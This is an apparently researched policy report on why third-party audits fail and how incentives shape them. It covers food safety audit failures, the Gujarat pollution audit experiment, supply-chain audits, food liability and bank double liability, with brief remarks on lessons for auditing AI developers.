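Kramer suspects that inspections have become softer. The SEC has replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. Accounting firms can challenge findings in a draft report, first before the board and then before the SEC, and those challenges are secret by law. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's the last. Kramer thinks successful challenges are a plausible reason. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but has not published one for this year's.

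This evidence is circumstantial, and Kramer concedes that any explanation is speculative. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% in inspections before the new board took office. But better audits are unlikely to explain all of the latest fall, because it was large and occurred at four firms at once, with no announced change in how they work.

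The draft reports would help to settle the question, because if they list many more deficiencies than the PCAOB published, the firms' work improved less than the final figures imply. Kramer suggests that the companies' audit committees, the board members who oversee their auditors, ask the accounting firms whether any findings changed between the draft and the final report, and why. Congress could put similar questions to the PCAOB and the SEC. The drafts would not show whether inspectors themselves had become more lenient. To find that out, a separate team would have to re-inspect a sample of the same audits without knowing the first result.

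## Cases in which audits missed food and financial disasters

Public inspectors check the accountants who audit listed companies in the United States, but the country's private food auditors have mostly worked without such supervision. Large manufacturers and retailers require their suppliers to pass regular audits, and the supplier usually hires and pays the auditor. Several suppliers earned high marks shortly before their products killed people. Journalists and congressional staff then reconstructed what the auditors had done.

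### A peanut plant rated "superior"

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanuts and peanut paste to manufacturers such as Kellogg. In March 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking (AIB) rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior", although the company's own tests had been finding Salmonella in its products since at least June 2007. According to The New York Times' *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), the Salmonella outbreak probably killed nine people and made about 22,500 ill, only about 3% of whom appeared in official figures.

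The company knew the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. When he asked for more time, the company agreed to pay for it only in future audits. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that Salmonella was a common danger in peanuts. The audit did not require him to test for it. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products but did not ask to see the results.

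Asking the plant for its Salmonella test results might not have revealed the contamination. Evidence at a later criminal trial established that managers had fabricated certificates declaring peanut butter free of Salmonella, according to a USA Today report quoted in *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*, a post on the food safety blog barfblog. In some cases the plant had not tested the product, and in others the tests had found contamination.

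AIB also had a financial reason to keep the plant's managers happy. The same auditor had first won their business in 2007 by contacting them himself. AIB's president said this raised no ethical problem because auditors earned a salary, not a commission. But AIB got nearly half its income from audits, so it still stood to lose money if strict auditors drove clients away.

Bart Stupak, the congressman who chaired hearings on the outbreak, released an e-mail in which an AIB auditor told the plant's manager that "we need to get your plant set up for any audit". *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (2009) links the e-mail to the "superior" rating but dates it to December 2008, nine months after the March audit. The e-mail is therefore better evidence of a cosy relationship between auditor and plant than of how the plant earned that rating.

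The plant's payments to AIB cannot fully explain why the audits failed. The insurer American International Group paid a different firm to audit the plant before selling the company insurance against the cost of recalls, so it had good reason to want an accurate audit. That firm listed nearly two dozen problems, called them minor and gave the plant 91 out of 100. State inspectors also found only minor problems.

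The audits may even have made matters worse. Plant workers told The Times that the good results were one reason they had not pursued their own concerns.

### Nestlé's own inspections

Nestlé USA sent its own employees to Blakely in 2002. They found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for dealing with microbes such as Salmonella. In 2006 they found similar problems at the company's Texas plant, and Nestlé USA rejected it as a supplier. Each inspection took a full day and cost about $1,800, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, while AIB's standard audit cost about $1,000. Kellogg estimated its losses from the recall at $65 million to $70 million, enough for 36,000 inspections at Nestlé's price.

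Nestlé's inspectors had only slightly more time than AIB's auditor. But the plant did not pay them, and their employer would have suffered if a contaminated ingredient had reached its products. They also looked specifically for a plan against microbes. Any of these differences could explain the result, as could changes at the plant between 2002 and 2008. Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009) reports that, despite the rejection, two Nestlé affiliates had to recall products, one selling ice cream in Puerto Rico and the other nutritional bars.

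Other buyers could have used an earlier outside audit as a warning. *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that congressman Henry Waxman told executives at one of the hearings that this audit had found no critical control points at the Georgia plant. A buyer who understood that finding would have known that the plant had no plan to kill Salmonella.

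### A cantaloupe farm that scored 96%

In July 2011 Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, scored 96% in an audit, earning a "superior" rating. Within weeks its melons had caused an outbreak of Listeria, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to old people. The official count in January 2012 was 146 cases and 30 deaths. *Outbreak* (Lytton, 2019) gives later totals of 147 cases and 33 deaths.

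The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) begins with an audit of the farm in August 2010, the year before the outbreak. The farm was washing its melons in recirculating water treated with chlorine, and the auditor gave it a score of 95%. One of the owners then asked him how they could improve. According to the owners, he called the recirculating water a possible "hotspot" for contamination and advised them to consider other equipment. The auditor told committee staff he couldn't remember whether he had given any advice.

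The farm bought second-hand machinery that had been used for potatoes. The machinery sprayed the melons with fresh water, which looked cleaner, and the farm stopped adding chlorine. Lytton explains that without a disinfectant, the spray spread bacteria from melon to melon and over the equipment. FDA officials named the machinery and the untreated water as two probable causes of the outbreak.

A second auditor spent about four hours at the farm in July 2011. He worked for a subcontractor of Primus Labs, a large audit firm that the farm had picked from a retailer's list of about ten. He wrote on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no disinfectant, but he deducted no points because Primus's policy was to deduct them only for violations of FDA regulations. The FDA had no specific regulations for processing cantaloupes, only draft guidance published in 2009. Its officials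 said that following the existing guidance would probably have prevented the outbreak.

The auditor had therefore recorded a probable cause of the deaths while giving the farm a nearly perfect score. Primus's president told the committee's staff that its audits measured compliance with baseline industry standards, and that the firm lacked the expertise to decide which better practices the industry should adopt. A buyer could still have acted on the front page of the report, but executives at the farm's distributor could not recall any buyer asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

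### Enron's accounts and mortgage ratings

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing accounts that hid much of its debt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts while also selling Enron consulting services, so it risked losing both kinds of business if it challenged them. The legal scholar Sean O'Connor attributes this conflict of interest to how American law structures audits. Auditors are supposed to serve the investing public, but investors neither hire nor fire them, and the audited company's board manages the relationship. Companies still paid their own auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

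Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities, and investors who could not examine each loan relied on the agencies' ratings. A 2012 USA Today editorial, reprinted by the university blog Penn State Food Safety, points out that the sellers of these securities hired and paid the agencies, which gave their top rating to bundles of bad mortgages. The fees gave the agencies a reason to rate generously, although they may also have made honest mistakes about the housing market.

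### Four causes of failure

An audit can miss a danger because of who pays for it, what its standard covers, how much the auditor is allowed to see, or how well the auditor understands the hazard. Fixing one of these problems may achieve little if the others remain. If a retailer had paid for the Jensen audit but kept Primus's scoring rule, the farm would still have lost no points for its untreated water. A peanut specialist at Blakely would have known to ask about Salmonella, but the managers could still have handed over false certificates. An auditor who collected samples wouldn't have had to trust the certificates, though a few samples can miss bacteria in a large plant.

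A standard can also cover too little of the supply chain. In 2007 AIB gave an "excellent" rating to the plant that made Veggie Booty, a children's snack. According to The Times, Salmonella reached the snack in spices from a supplier that the audit had not covered.

Even an audit that finds problems can fail to prevent harm if nobody acts on its findings. Auditors found numerous faults at Nebraska Beef in the months before officials linked the company to an E. coli outbreak in 2006. The company had not carried out the auditors' recommendations, though it disputed that it was to blame for the outbreak.

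AI audits could fail in the same ways. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a dangerous gap in the framework may not affect the result, just as the missing disinfectant did not affect Jensen's score.

### Who could supervise the auditors

*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) argues that auditors have a reason to be less thorough because they compete for suppliers who want the cheapest certificate they can get. It surveys several remedies, and Lytton later assessed the main ones in more detail. According to the Canadian lawyer Ronald Doering, the paper concludes that there are still too few financial incentives for rigorous audits.

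One remedy is for buyers to inspect farms themselves or pay for the audits. Many companies with brands to protect use their own inspectors, whom they consider more reliable, but this is impractical for supermarkets that buy fresh produce from a large and changing set of farms. Paying outside auditors would remove the conflict of interest, but buyers that use auctions or distributors often don't know which farm grew the food until after the harvest, when it is too late to audit how it was grown. A shared fund would solve this problem, but buyers seem unwilling to bear the cost of organising one. Each also has a reason to let its rivals pay, since a safer farm benefits everyone who buys from it.

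Industry can also pay for government auditors. California companies that handle leafy vegetables contribute to a fund for state inspectors, who must tell the health authorities about any imminent danger. Government inspectors carried out 470 of these audits in the 2015–16 season, and there were 4,224 audits of farms and handlers under federal programmes in 2016. By comparison, the private auditor Primus alone was doing about 15,000 audits a year by 2012. Lytton calls it a mystery that so many buyers rely on private auditors paid by suppliers, and suggests lower prices and more flexible standards as possible reasons. The state inspectors at Blakely did no better than private auditors, and there is little research on whether government auditors do better in general.

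Accreditation means another body checks the audit firm. International standards require an accredited firm to have written rules on conflicts of interest and an oversight committee that includes buyers, consumer groups and government agencies. The committee must be free to investigate breaches and report serious ones. These safeguards depend on the accreditor noticing conflicts of interest. Bloomberg Markets found that AIB's chairman and vice chairman were executives of food companies that used AIB's audits, according to a summary on barfblog. An official at the American National Standards Institute, which oversaw private auditors for an industry food safety initiative, said he had not known this. The companies denied that it affected their audits.

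Lytton is more hopeful about letting victims sue negligent auditors. This would make inflating a score risky and give lawyers who are paid only when they win a reason to search for bad audits. But auditors might protect themselves by sticking to checklists, as the Jensen auditor did, or refuse to audit the riskiest foods. Courts would also judge them largely by their profession's own standards, so liability may do more to enforce those standards than to raise them.

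Lytton admits that evidence from other professions is limited. His best example is American anaesthetists, whose professional society reviewed more than 4,000 malpractice insurance files and found that breathing problems were more harmful and more preventable than other injuries. The society promoted better equipment and new guidelines, and injuries fell sharply.

Government can supervise private auditors without replacing them. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, studied eight federal programmes in which private bodies approved by an agency check products such as medical devices and children's goods. In most of them, a company must still hire one of these bodies to show that it complies. McAllister recommends matching the programme to the danger of non-compliance, giving the agency and the public access to information, and committing the agency to continued oversight.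 In 2011 Congress told the FDA to set up an accreditation system for auditors of imported food, but did not require one for audits of American farms and factories.

Most of these remedies would make auditors more independent or more careful, but none would have lowered Jensen's score without a change to the rule that left out FDA guidance.

### How often audits fail

Investigators looked into these audits because people had died, so the cases cannot reveal how often audits fail.

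Critics often point out that companies responsible for outbreaks had passed their audits. Mansour Samadpour, who runs a food-testing company, said that every company he had seen with an outbreak or recall had a series of very high scores. If nearly every company passes, those with outbreaks would often have passed too, even if the audits were fairly informative. Primus passed 98.7% of the sites it audited in 2010. If the sites that failed were ten times as likely to cause an outbreak as those that passed, and all of them kept selling, sites that had passed would still cause about 88% of the outbreaks.

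The high pass rate suggests leniency but doesn't prove it. Primus failed a site for scoring below 80% or for a single "egregious" fault, so a site could pass with several major deficiencies, as Jensen Farms did with three. But a strict auditor might also pass nearly everyone if its clients knew the requirements and prepared well. To tell leniency from good preparation, independent inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the sites that passed and count how many were unsafe.

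The cases also leave the effect of payment uncertain, because the narrow standard, the limited access and the auditor's ignorance of the hazard could also explain the failure at Blakely. The USA Today editorial proposed that retailers assign auditors at random from a pool. A produce industry representative replied that the idea was flawed, because the industry already rotated auditors and growers wanted to learn from audits as well as pass them. Settling this would take an experiment that changed how auditors were chosen and paid at some firms but not at others.

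## An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They worked with the state's regulator so that about half of 473 industrial plants no longer chose or paid their own auditors, while the other plants still did.

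The plants had the same power over their auditors that Peanut Corporation of America had over AIB and Enron had over Arthur Andersen. A frontier developer that hired its own auditor would have it too. Pollution is also easier to study than most of what auditors examine. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions a few days later, so researchers can detect false reporting without waiting for a disaster to expose it.

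### The old audit market

Farmers went to court in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court then ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor had to visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution and recommend improvements.

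The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up, but the court refused.

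### What the experiment changed

The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in the treatment group and 240 in the control group, which kept the old system. They changed four things for the treatment group:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
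- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the places where auditors had taken readings, typically about ten days later, and measured the same pollutants.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

If each visit had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have about an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

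Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who took real readings instead of inventing them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per plant. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, so many auditors made no more profit from an honest audit under the new system than from a false one under the old system.

### What auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept soot and dust from their boiler chimneys within the legal limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

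Honest readings could cluster just under a limit if plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law requires, but then the rechecks would have found the same cluster, and they did not. Audits under the old system also failed to identify some of the cleanest plants, as well as the dirtiest. The rechecks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

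Across all the pollutants, the comparison was as follows. Some of the figures are calculated from the study's estimates, so they are approximate.

| Readings within the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors falsely reported 29% of readings in the control group as compliant, and that the new system cut such reports by about 80%. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting. But this variation should produce errors in both directions, and the auditors' errors mostly favoured the plants.

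About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, so the comparison of auditors' readings with rechecks could not include them. Treatment and control plants filed at similar rates, and adjusting for the kinds of plant that filed did not change the main conclusions.

### The same auditors under both systems

The experiment assigned plants to the treatment group at random, but audit firms volunteered to work there. If honest firms had volunteered and lenient ones had stayed in the old market, the treatment reports would have been more accurate without any auditor changing its behaviour. In that case, a government that adopted the new system everywhere would have had to use the lenient firms too, and might have gained little.

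Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare a firm's reports on plants that had hired it with its reports on plants the researchers had assigned it to. Over the two years, auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at treatment plants than at control plants. The difference was 18 points when comparing reports by the same firm.

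This is good evidence that the auditors responded to their incentives. The firms already knew how to measure pollution accurately, and did so when the arrangement rewarded it. Higher income alone can't explain the difference, because a firm that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing. The evidence is weaker on how much auditors understated pollution. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' readings with the rechecks, the estimated improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

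### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The legal limit was 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit.

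Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings. A few control plants with extremely high readings raised the estimate a lot, and capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had records of serious violations.

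The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties help explain why pollution could fall so much with little change in compliance. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found one at more than ten times the limit. A plant that cut its emissions from twelve times the limit to four times would still be breaking the law, but would be much less likely to face either penalty.

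The honest reports therefore seem to have worked because plants feared punishment, as the theory of detection and penalties predicts. But the penalty records come from the regulator's own inspections, so this explanation of the plants' response to the audits is partly an inference about what their managers expected.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage from pollution and leave out some of the cost of reducing it.

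### Which part of the package mattered

Every plant in the treatment group received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, rechecks or pay for accuracy would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues expected the reforms to depend on one another. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could keep a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. With rechecks alone, plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment at the old prices would have left auditors without enough money to take the measurements.

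Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no similar jump at control plants. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at control plants also reported more accurately after a recheck at one of their clients, which suggests that rechecks improved accuracy on their own.

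The old system was also unusually bad, so changing who hires auditors may achieve less where they already fear losing a valuable reputation or charge enough to cover the work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges doing the rechecks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The rechecks worked because pollution can be measured twice in much the same way. A second accountant can reopen a company's files but may reasonably disagree with the first about what a doubtful loan is worth. In AI, a second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, but would find it harder to recheck a judgement that the developer's safety staff had enough authority. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and their task was fairly standard. Duflo and colleagues suggest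 assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because learning a client's books takes time.

### Evidence from supply-chain audits

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied many more audits but did not run an experiment. One of the world's largest supply-chain auditing companies gave them the results of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors had checked whether factories making clothes, toys, electronics and other goods followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits.

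Factories differ in ways that could affect both who pays for an audit and how many violations they have. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory at different times, allowing for changes such as the size and training of the audit team. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the customer paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

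A familiar auditor may become too friendly with the managers, or keep looking for the same problems and miss new ones. Rotating auditors would help in either case, though a new auditor would know less about the factory. Other differences between teams were unrelated to money. Teams with more training in auditing found more violations, and all-male teams recorded fewer than all-female or mixed teams.

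Short and colleagues had no rechecks, so they could not tell how many violations each team had missed. A factory might also have improved between an audit that the customer paid for and a later one that the factory paid for itself. They controlled for the year and the factory's number of previous audits, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

The effect of payment looks small compared with the results from Gujarat. Auditors there reported about 17% of readings as over the limit at control plants, which kept the old system, and about 32% at treatment plants, which used the new one. One likely reason payment had a smaller effect in the supply-chain study is that customers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid often had little power to replace the auditor. If that explanation is right, letting a company choose its auditor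 does more harm than having it pay the auditor, but neither study tested the two separately.

Duflo and colleagues cite studies of credit ratings that also suggest the prospect of future business can influence a rater. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

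### What Gujarat did afterwards

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the court did not approve it until 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes software that has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015. The regulator thus kept random assignment and fixed fees, though the plants now pay them, where a research fund did before.

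The regulator did not keep the rechecks. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* had said that the new rules required auditors' work to be double-checked. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports without sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions it considered practicable and had left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

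India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits the government, later examined environmental audit reports from 26 large plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' chimney readings and those from government inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the plant's total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and the public could not see the reports.

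These faults do not prove that auditors had gone back to lying, since readings taken on different days can differ and poor instructions may explain some of the missing figures. But without random rechecks, nobody can calculate a rate of false reporting to compare with the 29% under the old system. The regulator also had fewer people to act on what it received. The number of permits it had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020, yet in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts.

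Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of Gujarat's scheme, but in 2019 both still let plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for a new profession of registered environmental auditors. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* welcomes the possibility of random allocation under these rules, but argues that independence will also require pooled payment, rotation and strong penalties for false reports. It adds that in May 2025 nearly a fifth of the posts at India's central pollution regulator were vacant.

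## Court records on liability for unsafe food and failed banks

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat mostly because plants feared the regulator's penalties. Liability adds a penalty that no regulator has to impose, because people who are harmed can sue. American food companies have long faced that threat. Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders faced a stronger one, since they had to help repay depositors if their bank failed.

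### What juries awarded

Trial Magazine's *Serving Up Trouble* explains that food-poisoning cases are strict-liability claims. Unlike many other plaintiffs, a victim doesn't have to find out what went wrong in the factory, but does have to prove that a particular food caused the illness. Buzby and Frenzen (1999), in *Food Safety and Product Liability*, estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 cases of food poisoning led to a lawsuit.

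Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco (2001), in *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness*, reviewed 175 jury trials from 1988 to 1997. Buzby and Frenzen (2004), in *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses*, break the results down by how ill the victim was:

| Severity | Trials | Won by the plaintiff | Average award, counting lost cases as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 6 | 66.7% | $183,053 |
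| Hospital treatment | 60 | 31.7% | $44,713 |
| Less severe illness | 109 | 29.4% | $32,563 |
| All | 175 | 31.4% | $41,888 |

The averages overstate the plaintiffs' prospects. More than two-thirds of the plaintiffs received nothing, and two awards made up 51% of the total amount. The median award among the 55 winners was $25,560.

A larger set of trials had similar results. *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* (Mahdu, 2015) found that plaintiffs won 34.8% of 511 jury trials between 1979 and 2014, with a median award of $32,264. The periods covered by the two sets overlap, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

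Bovay (2022), in *Food safety, reputation, and regulation*, puts the total that juries awarded over those 36 years at $49.2 million, or about $1.4 million a year, while foodborne illness costs the United States more than $15 billion a year. Bovay concludes that the threat of liability is not a major deterrent. The total excludes private settlements, but even if those were a hundred times the jury awards, companies would have paid for less than 1% of the harm.

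### Why so few victims sue

Salmonella usually takes hours or days to make someone ill, and Listeria can take weeks. By then the victim has eaten many other meals and thrown away the leftovers. Unless health officials find other people with the same strain, it may be impossible to tell which food caused the illness. Bovay points out that a small farm is unlikely to be identified, because it makes too few people ill for officials to notice an outbreak. Even in the large spinach outbreak of 2006 and the tomato outbreak of 2008, officials could not immediately find the source.

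Even a victim who knows the source may decide that suing isn't worth the expense. Buzby and Frenzen found that companies paid compensation in 56% of 294 cases, but the median payment was only $2,000 before legal fees. According to Mahdu, plaintiffs were more likely to win if the pathogen was known, and less likely to win if the company called expert witnesses or had "deep pockets", although rich defendants paid more when they lost.

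However, jury trials are an unrepresentative sample of claims. The USDA Economic Research Service reported that legal observers suspected companies of settling perhaps 95% of claims confidentially. The settled claims are probably stronger, because a company that expects to lose has reason to settle, whereas cases that go to trial often involve a dispute about what caused the illness. The 31.4% success rate at trial is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect when its food has clearly made someone ill.

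*Check Please* (Marks 2013) analysed 320 publicly recorded settlements and verdicts over unsafe food from 2000 to 2011. Plaintiffs recovered more when they settled, and Marks concludes that settlements give companies a strong signal to improve safety, while jury trials may not. Marks infers this from who was paid and how much, and did not measure whether the companies' food became safer. When settlements are secret, the signal is weaker because rivals don't learn how much an outbreak cost. Liability insurance can also weaken it by covering much of what the responsible company owes.

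Comparing states could in principle show whether liability prevents illness. *Foodborne illnesses and product liability in the U.S* (Bahalou Horeh, Elbakidze and Sant'Anna, 2022) uses data for 1998 to 2018 to compare states with and without a rule combining strict liability and punitive damages (extra damages meant as punishment). States with the rule had more reported illness, but there was no robust link between the rule and hospital admissions or deaths. The prospect of compensation may explain the higher numbers by encouraging people to report illness or by making consumers less careful.

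Neither explanation has firm support. The main comparison depends on the few states that changed their law. Nearly all of them did so in 1999, only a year after the data begin. The result also disappeared under one alternative statistical method. An earlier study by Loureiro, using data from 1990 to 2000, found that strict liability and punitive damages reduced reported illness.

### Large outbreaks

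Lawyers had a much easier task after the 1993 Jack in the Box outbreak because investigators had traced most of the illnesses to one restaurant chain. A company in that position can expect to pay for far more than 1% of the harm it causes, so averages across all food poisoning understate the threat of liability to a large company with a recognisable product.

Many food-safety lawyers believe that outbreaks of this kind, and the claims that follow them, changed the industry. Food Poisoning Bulletin (2024), which quotes a lawyer who represents victims, lists several changes that followed outbreaks, including the federal ban on ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7, the strain in the Jack in the Box hamburgers. It also reports that, after a 2002 Listeria outbreak in poultry killed seven people, producers had to start testing lunch meat and holding it until the results arrived.

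Both examples are new government rules, so they are good evidence that outbreaks lead to regulation but weaker evidence that having to pay damages makes companies more careful. After the Jack in the Box outbreak, bad publicity, lawsuits and the ban on contaminated beef all came within about two years, and nobody has separated their effects.

Loss of customers may matter more than any of them. Bovay cites a study of the 2008 scandal in which Chinese dairy companies put the chemical melamine in milk products. Export revenue fell by 84% at the companies responsible and by 54% at companies whose milk was clean. A lost reputation is therefore a severe penalty, but it also falls on companies that did nothing wrong. Contracts can also shift losses away from those responsible. When officials traced a 2018 E. coli outbreak to lettuce from a single California farm, processors bore most of the cost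 and growers very little.

Better tracing helps both victims and customers identify the company responsible for unsafe food. Officials are now much better than they were in 2006 at using genetic analysis to match bacteria from patients in different places and trace them to a common source. Marks found that victims recovered more compensation in states with efficient public health reporting. Government spending on investigating outbreaks thus strengthens private liability without any change to liability law.

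Criminal law can punish people whom damages may not affect. Stewart Parnell, the head of Peanut Corporation of America, authorised shipments he knew contained Salmonella. According to Food Poisoning Bulletin, he was the first company executive convicted of a federal felony in a food safety case. Prosecutors had proof that Parnell knew about the contamination, which they would not have had against a manager who never ordered a test.

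### Bank owners who could lose twice

Losses from a failed bank are easier to prove than harm from unsafe food. Depositors know who owes them money, and an official can calculate how much is missing, but the bank can't pay. American lawmakers responded with a rule called double liability, under which shareholders of a failed bank lost their investment and could also owe up to the face value of their shares.

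Suppose a bank has issued 10,000 shares with a face value of $100, and fails owing its depositors $10 million. If its assets sell for $9.4 million, shareholders owe $60 a share. If the assets sell for only $8.5 million, shareholders owe the full $100 a share, which raises $1 million, and the depositors lose the remaining $500,000. The rule partly solved the judgment-proof problem, because the owners might still have money after the bank ran out.

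Courts enforced double liability strictly. An owner who sold shares after the bank got into trouble remained liable, and in some states a seller could be liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay. Directors had to own shares and managers usually held many, so the people who decided which loans to make could be held liable themselves.

All national banks had double liability, but each state set the rule for the banks it regulated. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to study the Great Depression. It compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks across six states with single liability, such as New Jersey, and six neighbouring states with double liability, such as New York. The banks in each comparison were similar in size and in the same district of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because the districts handled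 the crisis differently. The study also chose states where national banks had failed at similar rates, a sign that the local economies had suffered similar shocks.

The table shows what happened to the banks between the end of 1928 and February 1933. The first two rates are calculated from the study's estimates.

| Outcome | Rate under double liability | Difference under single liability |
|---|---|---|
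| Closed permanently | 15.5% | +3.1 points |
| Taken over by another bank | 8.6% | +5.9 points |
| Closed temporarily | 3.3% | −0.9 points |
| Raised new capital after losses | 2.1% | +0.7 points |
| Any of these | 29% | +8.4 points |

Banks with single liability were thus 29% more likely to get into trouble. Most of the difference came from takeovers. In the Depression, takeovers usually weren't a sign of success, though they can be in normal times. In 84% of the deals with adequate records, the banks involved had written down their capital.

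Double liability brought in money only after a bank had failed, so unlike extra capital, it could not absorb losses beforehand. If it prevented failures, it must have done so by changing people's behavior. Before the Depression, single-liability banks had borrowed about as heavily as double-liability banks and held about as much cash. Aldunate and colleagues therefore think that single-liability banks made riskier loans, or gambled more once they began losing money. Panicking depositors are a less likely explanation, because unpaid loans accounted for much more of the difference in permanent closures than heavy withdrawals did.

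The overall estimate is statistically significant, but it comes from only 12 states, which may have differed in other ways. Controlling for all the measured differences in regulation at once reduces the estimate from 8.4 points to 6.3. Using national banks to adjust for local conditions raises it to about 10 points but makes it less precise. A result that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

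### Did depositors become less careful?

Double liability also protected depositors, which gave them less reason to watch their bank. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, argue that this may have cancelled out the benefit. They compared Federal Reserve member banks in New York and New Jersey and found no evidence that double-liability banks held more cash or capital before the Depression. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost about an extra 2.75% of their deposits every six months.

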